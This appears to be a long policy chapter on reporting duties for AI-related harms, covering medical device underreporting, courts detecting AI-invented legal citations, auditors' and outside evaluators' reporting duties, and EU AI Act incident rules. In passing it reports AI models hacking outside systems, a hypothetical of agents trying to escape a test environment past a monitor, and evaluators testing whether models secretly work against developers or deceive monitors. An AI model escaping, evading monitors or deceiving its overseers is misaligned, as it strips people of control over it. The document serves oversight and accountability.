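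The figure probably comes from a GAO survey of American hospitals, which *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987) described to Congress. The GAO asked staff about problems that occurred in 1984 with ten kinds of device that experts considered troublesome, then traced each report from one organisation to the next. Of an estimated 1,175 problems, hospitals had reported about 51% to someone outside. Manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%. Hospitals had no federal duty to report at the time, and the manufacturers' duty began only in December 1984. Only 9% of the problems had injured anyone. The figure therefore describes the underreporting of all kinds of device problems four decades ago, and is not a sound basis for calculating how many AI injuries go unreported today.

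Newer evidence suggests the losses remain large. Craig and colleagues obtained records from an Australian health service whose 200 ventilators each failed about once a year. The service had reported none of these failures to the national regulator. If the country's 4,170 intensive care ventilators fail equally often, the regulator should receive about 4,000 reports a year, but it received an average of 15, less than 0.4%. This estimate extrapolates from one health service, and the researchers could not tell how many failures had put a patient at risk.

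A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a report. According to Fenske (2017), the FDA began inspecting 17 American hospitals in December 2015 after one kind of device had spread cancer and another had spread infections. The agency's database contained no reports matching these harms.

Nobody has a comparable rate for AI, because nobody has counted the harms that reports should be compared with. Ren and colleagues offer an indirect clue. They could match reports in the FDA's database to only 52 of the 903 AI devices, and 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report. Some of these recalls may have followed a manufacturer's own tests, and matching by name can miss reports. But in most cases, the main US system for reporting harm had no visible record of whatever prompted the recall.

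Near misses seem especially rare in the records. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Of these, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. In ordinary use, near misses are probably much more common than injuries, so the low share suggests that staff correct the software's errors without reporting them.

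### Which step to improve

Suppose an AI system harms 1,000 patients. Staff notice 500 of the harms, trace 200 of those to the AI and report 20, so 98% go unreported. These numbers are invented, but the rate of under-reporting is not far from what Hazell and Shakir found for drugs.

| Step | Success rate now | Reports if the rate rises by 10 points | Reports if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
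| Noticing the harm | 50% | 24 | 40 |
| Tracing it to the AI | 40% | 25 | 50 |
| Reporting it | 10% | 40 | 200 |

Effort spent on reporting adds the most reports because reporting has the lowest rate. Ten more percentage points double a rate of 10% but raise a rate of 50% by only a fifth. Once staff report half of what they trace, there are 100 reports, and ten more points would then add slightly more if they went to tracing (125 reports) than to reporting (120). Even if staff reported everything they traced, 800 of the 1,000 harms would still go unreported.

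Training can improve reporting quickly, at least for a while. Craig and colleagues describe an Australian programme that taught staff at two healthcare facilities what to report and how. Reports from one facility rose tenfold, but they had returned to their original level a year after the training ended. The programme produced no increase where managers gave it little support.

Staff in that programme had also believed that a report in the hospital's own system would reach the regulator. Craig and colleagues list other reasons for not reporting, including fear of blame, lack of time and a belief that reports achieve nothing. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting of drug reactions to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.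 A legal duty may reduce some of the ignorance about reporting, but it won't give professionals more time to do it.

Tracing may be cheaper to improve than these figures suggest, since software can do most of it. If the patient's record automatically shows which AI system and version ran and what the result was, a doctor investigating a delayed operation can look this up instead of guessing.

### How courts catch invented citations

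When a lawyer asks an AI model for supporting cases, the model sometimes invents one, with a name, a date and quotations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find several of them and told the court. The judge couldn't find them either, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and in June 2023 imposed a $5,000 fine.

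Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a basis in law. A lawyer who cites a case that an AI invented, without looking it up, has usually broken this rule, even if he honestly believed the case was real. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt in their own versions, add a duty of candour, which forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any important one they have already made. Because this duty depends on what the lawyer knows, it matters most after somebody has discovered that the case is fake.

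Another model rule requires lawyers to report other lawyers whose misconduct raises a substantial question about their honesty or fitness to practise. Carelessly citing an invented case may not meet that standard. But opposing lawyers seldom need a duty to expose invented cases, because doing so helps their clients.

Courts have started to require checks on legal citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. Lawyers who buy specialised software still face the risk of hallucinated material. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

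Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, collects the resulting court decisions. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes *Mata* and records which AI tool a party used, if known. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. The list had grown by about five cases a day since the end of 2025.

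This growth could reflect more use of AI, greater suspicion among judges or a more thorough database. The total includes people who represent themselves, who have no professional duties. It also misses cases that never lead to a written decision. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued an opinion. Nobody knows how many filings contain an invented case that both the opponent and the judge overlooked.

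### Why detection works better in court

A legal brief goes to the judge and opposing counsel, and usually into a public file. Its citations are easy to check, because searching for a case takes only a minute or two. Opposing counsel also has a paying client who benefits from any mistake. Noticing an error and tracing it to AI, the first two steps in the medical example, become almost the same step, since a plausible case that does not exist is a strong sign of AI use.

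Detection should be much weaker where these conditions are missing. A client who receives bad advice in a private letter has no opponent to check it. If an AI tool cites a real case but gets its meaning slightly wrong, the other side must read the case and dispute that meaning to expose the error. The database therefore shows how often courts catch the errors they are best at catching, and is weak evidence of the quality of legal work done with AI.

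Conditions in a hospital are almost the opposite of those in a court. Its records are confidential, the right triage ranking may become clear only hours later, and nobody on the ward gains by proving the software wrong. The hospital could create some of the conditions courts already have, for example by paying a second nurse to rank a random sample of patients without seeing the software's ranking, and then examining the disagreements. This would also find errors that had harmed no one.

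Courts are much worse at passing on what they find. They penalize the lawyer, but no general rule requires anyone to send the decision to the company whose model generated the fake case. The figures exist because one researcher decided to collect them.

### Five choices in drafting a duty

Anyone drafting a duty to report for people who use AI has to decide what triggers it, who receives the report, how soon it is due, what protection the reporter gets and what happens to those who fail to report.

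"Malfunction" is a poor trigger for reporting because a professional often can't tell whether a wrong output is one. A trigger based on what she saw would be easier to apply. She would report any serious harm in which an AI output may have played a part, whether or not a person also made a mistake. Near misses could count when someone overrode an output that would probably have caused serious harm. Catching patterns requires a separate duty on the deployer to regularly compare error rates between groups of patients or clients. Babic and colleagues also propose that manufacturers report every three months on important changes in training data or in how people use the device.

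Professionals should send reports somewhere they already report to, and the reports should be forwarded automatically from there. Otherwise people will assume, as the Australian staff did, that the regulator already knows. A copy should go to a public body that can compare reports from different deployers, because forwarding reports only to the developer is risky. In the GAO's survey, over half the reports that hospitals sent through the manufacturers' channel went only to regional offices, and many apparently got no further. Some systems have no professional user. Morrell and colleagues argue that patients cannot judge autonomous medical AI as well as doctors can, and would have a doctor oversee many such products.

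A short deadline helps preserve evidence, especially if the developer may soon update the model, but requiring a full explanation that quickly encourages guesswork. Reporting in two stages would avoid this. Professionals would send a brief notice within a few days recording the software version, input and output, and an analysis later. Some manufacturers miss even a 30-day deadline. A 2025 *BMJ* study of some 4.4 million device reports found that manufacturers were frequently late, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, BMJ Group reported.

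US device law has a good model for immunity. In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress barred private lawsuits from using reports made by hospitals, their staff and doctors, unless the person reporting knew the information was false. The FDA's regulation adds that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault, and it restricts when the agency may reveal which hospital reported. An injured patient can still sue, but has to prove the case with other evidence. Aviation's confidential reporting system is another model. Neither kind of immunity stops an employer from informally punishing a nurse who reports, so professionals with a duty to report also need protection against retaliation.

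Penalties for hospitals that fail to report can include fines and even imprisonment, according to FindLaw's *Users Facilities Requirements Under the Safe Medical Devices Act*. These penalties deter little if nobody detects the failure. An inspector could compare a sample of patient records with the reports a hospital has filed. With such checks, a modest fine would be a more credible threat than a severe one that nobody expects to pay. It makes sense to penalise organisations for having no working reporting system, and individuals only for deliberate concealment, because a nurse who could lose her licence over any judgement call will report everything.

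### Would a duty produce too many reports?

Critics of mandatory duties worry about defensive reporting, in which people report trivial events to protect themselves and the serious ones get lost. Critics often raise the same objection to child protection laws, which in many places require professionals to report suspected abuse.

Some device reports already look unnecessary. The maker of the glucose monitor filed both death reports that Babic and colleagues found, although nothing suggested that its device was to blame. The researchers also count the heart scan case as over-reporting, because the software had not failed. But the analysis had missed a patient's disease, so a rule that excluded the report would have lost useful information.

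Some unnecessary reports do more harm than others. A mistaken abuse investigation can harm a family, whereas a mistaken report about triage software mostly wastes the time of the people who write and read it. The demand on readers' time could still be a serious problem. The FDA received almost four times as many reports from device manufacturers in fiscal years 1991–1994 as in the previous four years, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997). But the agency did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the reported problems promptly, so the system failed to give the early warning that Congress had wanted.

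A sensible first step would be to require trained professionals and their employers to report serious harm involving AI, while keeping near-miss reports voluntary until whoever receives them has enough staff to read them.

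## Reporting duties for engineers, auditors and outside evaluators

A nurse sees an AI system's mistakes one patient at a time, while the engineers who build the system and the outsiders who check it can see its error rates before it reaches a hospital. But the company these engineers and outsiders would be reporting usually pays them or controls their access. Auditors of public companies face the same conflict of interest, and US securities law specifies whom they must tell and how soon. The rules for AI are looser: engineers have weakly enforced ethical codes, and outside evaluators rely on whatever terms they can negotiate with the developer.

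### When a manager overrules an engineer

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life or property, the NSPE's code of ethics requires the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code normally forbids engineers to reveal a client's information, but it makes an exception for disclosures that the code itself requires. It sets no deadline for notifying anyone and does not name the authority. For an unreleased AI model, no authority is as obvious a choice as the city's building department is for an unsafe bridge.

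The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members must report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", but members must judge when that is warranted. They should assess the situation carefully first, because misguided reports can also do harm.

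A recent case shows how little the ACM code firmly requires. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report described in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An ACM member on the staff would have met the code's firm obligation just by warning those executives.

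The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but nobody needs to be a member to work in AI. The code also doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends codes of conduct and whistleblower protection to hold AI companies accountable while legislators hesitate. She describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

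Codes of ethics may have little effect on decisions even when people read them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave workplace dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants who had the ACM code in front of them made much the same choices as those who did not. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show whether a code helps someone who wants to object and needs support.

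### What a licence adds

American states license engineers, usually requiring an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two exams. The model rules for state licensing boards include a duty much like the NSPE's, and in states that adopt it, engineers who keep quiet about a danger can lose their licences. Boards do use this power, though often only after a disaster. Missouri's board eventually revoked the licences of two engineers after walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people.

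Most AI staff have no engineering licence because no law requires one. States generally exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and they rarely require a licence to write software. The national council of licensing boards offered a software engineering exam from 2013 to 2019, but dropped it after only 81 people had taken it.

The main argument for licensing AI engineers is that it would make them more independent of their employers. A manager who dismisses an engineer cannot take away her licence, and an engineer can refuse an instruction without sounding disloyal by saying she would lose her licence. Engineers could also report problems to the licensing board.

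One argument against licensing AI engineers is that the exam would be hard to write. Examiners can test whether a candidate knows how much load a beam will bear, but AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to improve software. The knowledge needed to test frontier models is less settled now than ordinary software engineering was then. Hundreds of people may work on one model, so it is unclear whose signature would count. Licensing all of them would also keep out capable people, including many trained abroad or in other subjects, and the exemption for in-house engineers would have to end.

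Licensing a single role looks more promising because it avoids examining thousands of engineers on an unsettled subject. A law could require each frontier developer to name one person who signs its published safety claims, and let a public board bar her from the role if she signs something she knows to be false. She would need the right to see all the test results. However, the developer would still choose and pay her.

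### How Section 10A works

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. Its duties apply to auditors of companies that report to the SEC and begin when an auditor comes across signs of an illegal act.

| Situation | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor sees signs of an illegal act | The auditor works out whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts | None stated |
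| The act is likely and not clearly trivial | The auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows | As soon as practicable |
| The act matters to the accounts, nobody has put it right, and this should lead the auditor to qualify its opinion or resign | The auditor reports its conclusions to the board | As soon as practicable |
| The board receives that report | The company notifies the SEC and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | 1 business day |
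| The auditor receives no copy in time | The auditor sends its report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns | 1 more business day |

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by then, it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday. An auditor that resigns must still send its report. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over the conclusions in its report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

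This design gives the company a strong reason to go to the SEC first, since the SEC will find out anyway, and gives management ample opportunity to fix the problem before then. The weakness is that only the last two steps have fixed deadlines, so an auditor who keeps asking for more evidence can spend months on the earlier steps.

Section 10A could already apply to a few AI safety failures. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes. If a publicly traded developer broke the law by hiding a dangerous test result, and the likely fines and lawsuits were large enough to affect its accounts, its auditor would have to act. But financial auditors do not test models, and many serious dangers involve no illegal act.

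### Lawyers and pension advisers

Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2003, a lawyer who represents a company before the SEC and finds evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She may then tell the SEC in some circumstances, for example to prevent serious financial injury to investors, but she does not have to. The SEC had proposed requiring lawyers to withdraw and notify it when a company failed to respond. Lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

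The lawyers' rule also shows how drafting can weaken a reporting duty. Evidence counts only if it would be "unreasonable" for a prudent and competent lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer who would rather not report can use that double negative to justify staying silent.

Under section 70 of Britain's Pensions Act 2004, trustees, employers, administrators and professional advisers such as auditors and actuaries must each tell the Pensions Regulator about breaches of the law governing a pension scheme. The duty applies when they have reasonable cause to believe that a breach has happened and that it is likely to matter to the regulator. They must report in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. Doing so does not break a duty of confidence, although lawyers keep legal privilege. An individual who fails to report without a reasonable excuse can be fined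 up to £5,000, and an organisation up to £50,000.

Because the duty falls on several people at once, an actuary who keeps quiet about a breach has to worry that the auditor will report it. Such a duty risks producing too many minor reports, and critics of the previous pensions regulator complained that it spent too much time on minor breaches. The present regulator's guidance has sorted breaches into red ones to report, green ones to record but not report, and amber ones that call for judgment. A similar guide would help anyone deciding whether to report a model's odd test result.

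### How often auditors use their duty

The GAO counted only 29 Section 10A reports from the law's start to spring 2003, about four a year, in a market with more than 10,000 reporting companies. This period overlaps with the Enron and WorldCom scandals and most of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

The GAO's low count could mean that the threat worked and management fixed problems before auditors reported them to the board. It could also mean that auditors avoided reaching the conclusion that triggers the duty. But auditors exposed few of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, which suggests that they missed many serious problems, either because they failed to see them or because they chose not to look harder.

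Lawyers' reports up the ladder stay inside the company, so nobody publishes a count of them. The SEC has hardly ever brought a public case under the rule. The lawyers' duty may still have prevented some frauds, but there is little evidence either way.

Auditors hesitate to report fraud mainly because the client can replace them, as often happened to those who exposed a fraud in that study. They can lose large fees. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. An auditor who stays silent keeps the fees, and any penalty comes years later, if at all. Auditors exposed a larger share of detected frauds after the reforms of 2002, so these incentives can change.

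### Who pays outside evaluators and whom they may tell

Outside evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety measures, are the nearest thing AI has to auditors. No general law in the United States requires developers to give evaluators access.

Only some evaluators depend on developers for money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI says it offers to pay outside testers and that payment never depends on the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That rule is useful, but an evaluator without equity can still depend on the developer for its next contract, and even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for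 future access.

In September 2026 both companies promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

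OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes many of the terms. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

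Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

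The limits on talking to staff matter more. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

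An engineer with a worrying test result would therefore have to tell her employer that she wanted to talk. She may also remember that, as Koch points out, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been a contact for an outside evaluator.

These terms still improve on testing a finished model from outside. Being able to publish also helps an evaluator get attention. NPR reports that METR's recent findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. But permission to publish a report at the end of an assessment doesn't oblige an evaluator to tell an authority about a danger as soon as it appears.

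### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of its text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

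- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

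The original document had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord comes close to the first half of Section 10A. It has an outside checker, a route to independent directors and an expectation that the company will fix what the checker finds. It lacks the second half, in which a public authority is told about problems the directors leave unfixed. A company could keep most of its promises under the accord by hiring its auditor on time, even if it did nothing about a damning report.

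### A draft duty for evaluators

A law could add the missing half in five steps:

1. An evaluator who finds strong evidence that a published safety claim is materially false, or that the company is not controlling a serious danger, tells the company's head of safety in writing within 5 working days.
2. The company has 10 working days to correct the claim in public, bring the danger under control or show that the evaluator is wrong.
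3. If it does none of these, the evaluator reports to the independent board committee on the next working day.
4. The company notifies the public authority within 1 working day and sends the evaluator a copy.
5. If no copy arrives, the evaluator sends its own report to the authority within 1 more working day, even if it has resigned or the company has ended its contract.

The whole process takes at most 18 working days, or about three and a half weeks, compared with the 12 weeks OpenAI took to tell the Australian agency in the Medicare incident. An evaluator should skip the earlier steps if people could be seriously hurt in the meantime, or if it has good reason to think someone will destroy the evidence.

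No contract should be able to override the duty to report, and an evaluator who reports in good faith should be immune from lawsuits over the report. This protection has to be explicit, because whistleblower laws written for employees may not cover an outside organisation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators, meaning legal protection for those who follow agreed rules. A company that ends an evaluator's access within a year of a report should have to tell the authority why.

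A duty to report also needs an authority to receive the reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would be a natural recipient for reports of such statements. Reports of other dangers would need to go to an agency with technical staff.

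### An evaluator finds a false claim

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its monitoring software catches 99% of attempts by AI agents to break out of a test environment. An evaluator working in its offices stages 400 such attempts. The software misses 88 of them, rather than the 4 or so that the claim implies, so it catches only 78%. The developer replies that it measured the 99% on an earlier model. An engineer then tells the evaluator over lunch that her team knew before the announcement that the figure no longer held.

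Under terms like Apollo's, the evaluator could publish its test result in its final report, perhaps without some of the evidence. It could not publish the engineer's remark unless the company confirmed it or the evaluator found separate proof. Meanwhile, customers might rely on the 99% figure for months.

Under the draft duty, the evaluator writes to the head of safety that week. If the company corrects the figure on the ninth working day, the public gets the right number quickly and the process ends. But the attorney general never learns that the company may have known the claim was false, which matters because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The draft should therefore also require the correction to state when the company first had evidence of the error, and require the evaluator to keep its notices for the authority to inspect.

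If the company disputes the result instead, the evaluator has to decide whether the error is material. This is easy when the software caught only 78% of attempts. If it had caught 384, or 96%, the company might dismiss the difference as rounding, even though the software would have missed four times as many attempts as the company claimed. For safety claims, the evaluator should therefore compare failures rather than successes.

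The engineer's remark is harder to handle because it is the best evidence of what the company knew, but she could lose her job if the evaluator repeats it. The evaluator should pass on the substance without her name and tell the authority which documents to request. Even this may identify her if only a few people knew what she knew.

The case also shows that developers could avoid the duty by keeping their claims vague, as companies often do on their lawyers' advice. An evaluator can test a claim of 99%, but not a claim that a company takes "robust measures" against escape. The authority would therefore have to specify some of the figures that developers must publish and how to measure them.

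### Would companies grant less access?

The main objection to such a duty is that developers give evaluators access voluntarily. A developer that expects its evaluator to report to a prosecutor can choose a friendlier one, narrow the scope of the work or refuse access altogether. Its staff may also stop speaking freely to evaluators. The public would then lose the reports it gets now, and the duty would rarely apply.

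OpenAI's programme makes this worry credible. The company promised employee-like access, then narrowed it to a list of approved contacts before any law required evaluators to report anything. It is reasonable to expect tighter limits if evaluators had a legal duty to report. SEC officials yielded to a similar argument about lawyers.

Companies do not refuse audits to avoid the auditor's reporting duty under Section 10A, because they cannot sell shares to the American public without audited accounts. A reporting duty works much better when the client cannot do without the person who has it. For AI, this means requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to the most capable models, with a minimum scope set in law that includes private conversations with staff. The European Union's AI Act already does part of this. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself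 or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to a model, including its source code.

Even when developers must give evaluators access, they can still pick a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits, and the plants polluted less. The experiment shows that auditors' honesty can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered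 most. Pollution is also far easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive its monitors.

Compulsory access increases the risk that a developer's systems will be leaked, and few people have the skills to evaluate them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A law that required dozens of companies to admit evaluators next year would probably lead to many poor evaluations.

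While developers can still refuse access to outside evaluators, a full duty to report to an authority could well backfire by giving developers a reason to shut evaluators out. Legislators could start with protections that give developers less reason to do so. Evaluators would have the right to report a serious danger to an authority whatever their contract says, and developers would have to publish their terms of access and any requests they refused. Evaluators who are allowed but not required to report would still face the pressure that keeps auditors quiet, so the duty should follow once developers can no longer turn evaluators away.

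## Reports from customers, users and victims

A developer can turn away an outside evaluator, but its customers see how its systems behave every day. Business customers, such as hospitals and banks, use AI in their own work. Individual users ask a chatbot for advice or give an agent a task. Other people are affected by systems they never chose, such as loan applicants whose bank uses scoring software. A teenager who gets harmful advice from a chatbot is both a user and a victim.

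| Group | What they can see | What hides the AI's part | What they gain by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Results across many cases, and any logs they can get | Staff mistakes can look the same as software errors | A repair, but also evidence for anyone suing them |
| Individual users | Their own conversations | They know they are using AI, but may believe a wrong answer | Usually nothing, though researchers may get credit or a payment |
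| People affected by someone else's AI | The harm itself | Often nobody told them about the AI | Perhaps compensation or a new decision, after a long wait |

### What European law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed reporting duties for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI in products that safety laws already cover (Annex I of the Act) and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage (Annex III). The Act calls the developer of a high-risk system its "provider".

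The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. They must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the developer and the national authority without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the developer, and then the authority. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This last duty could help monitoring a lot, because a rejected applicant can't complain about a system if she doesn't know it was used.

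Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer must then report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, or 10 days if someone died. The limit is two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the deployer can't reach the developer, it has to make the report itself.

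The 2026 amendments delayed only part of this scheme. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of deployers' duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026, as originally scheduled. But it probably has little to apply to before December 2027, when the rules that define which systems are high-risk also start. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists it as a draft.

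Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and new copies of an exempt system are exempt too. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without any of these duties applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

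Even when the duties apply, they depend on somebody recognising the AI's part. If the triage hospital were in Europe, the burst appendix would probably be a serious incident, but the hospital would have nothing to report as long as it blamed staffing. By the time an insurance claim arrived two years later, the hospital may lawfully have deleted the logs. The nurse's near miss does not count as a serious incident. And if the software is legally a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while injuries fall under the separate rules for devices.

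Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these reports lead to separate investigations in different parts of the EU system. National authorities must notify the Commission of each serious incident, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

### Contract terms that do similar work

A hospital can ask for much of this in the contract, even before 2027 or outside Europe.

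The most basic contract term should require the software to log its version, the input and the output for every case. The hospital should keep its own copy of the logs for as long as a patient can sue, which is longer than six months for most medical claims.

A second term should require the hospital to tell the developer about a serious fault within, say, five working days, and the developer to tell all its other customers once it has confirmed the fault. This would fix the worst gap in the triage example, where the hospital that spots the problem has no way to warn the others that bought the software. The developer should also announce updates in advance, so that customers can compare results before and after.

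Audit rights would let the hospital test the software on its own past cases and ask for error rates by patient group. With those rights, it could have obtained the table that the developer's engineer made, and no one would have had to leak it.

The contract should leave the hospital free to discuss faults with regulators, other customers, researchers and the people affected. It can still protect patients' privacy and real trade secrets.

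Governments have already imposed terms like these in other fields. Makers of electronic health records used to forbid hospitals to discuss problems with their software. Under rules that followed the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, American developers of certified health software can no longer ban customers from discussing its security or usability. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical technology services to include audit rights and notice of important developments. These rules show that such terms are workable, but not how many faults they reveal.

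A small clinic can't make a large developer accept such terms, so public buyers or groups of hospitals would have to negotiate them. Contracts are also weaker than laws in that only the parties can enforce them, and a hospital and a developer that both fear a lawsuit may prefer to keep quiet.

### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Companies have handled outsiders' reports of security bugs for decades. A typical bug is in one company's code, anyone who follows the same steps can reproduce it, and the company can fix it with a patch.

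An AI model may give dangerous advice in 3 of every 100 attempts at the same question. If the developer checks a report of this by asking the question 20 times, there is a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none of the answers will be dangerous, and the developer might then close the report. A useful report therefore has to include how often the problem occurred, in which version and after what earlier conversation. People can also disagree about whether an answer is a flaw, and retraining may make the flaw rarer without removing it.

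The same flaw can also affect several companies' models, as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) often do. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a careful researcher might need a day or more to fill in the reporting forms for a dozen organisations. Collecting evidence can also be a crime, as when it involves possessing sexual images of children.

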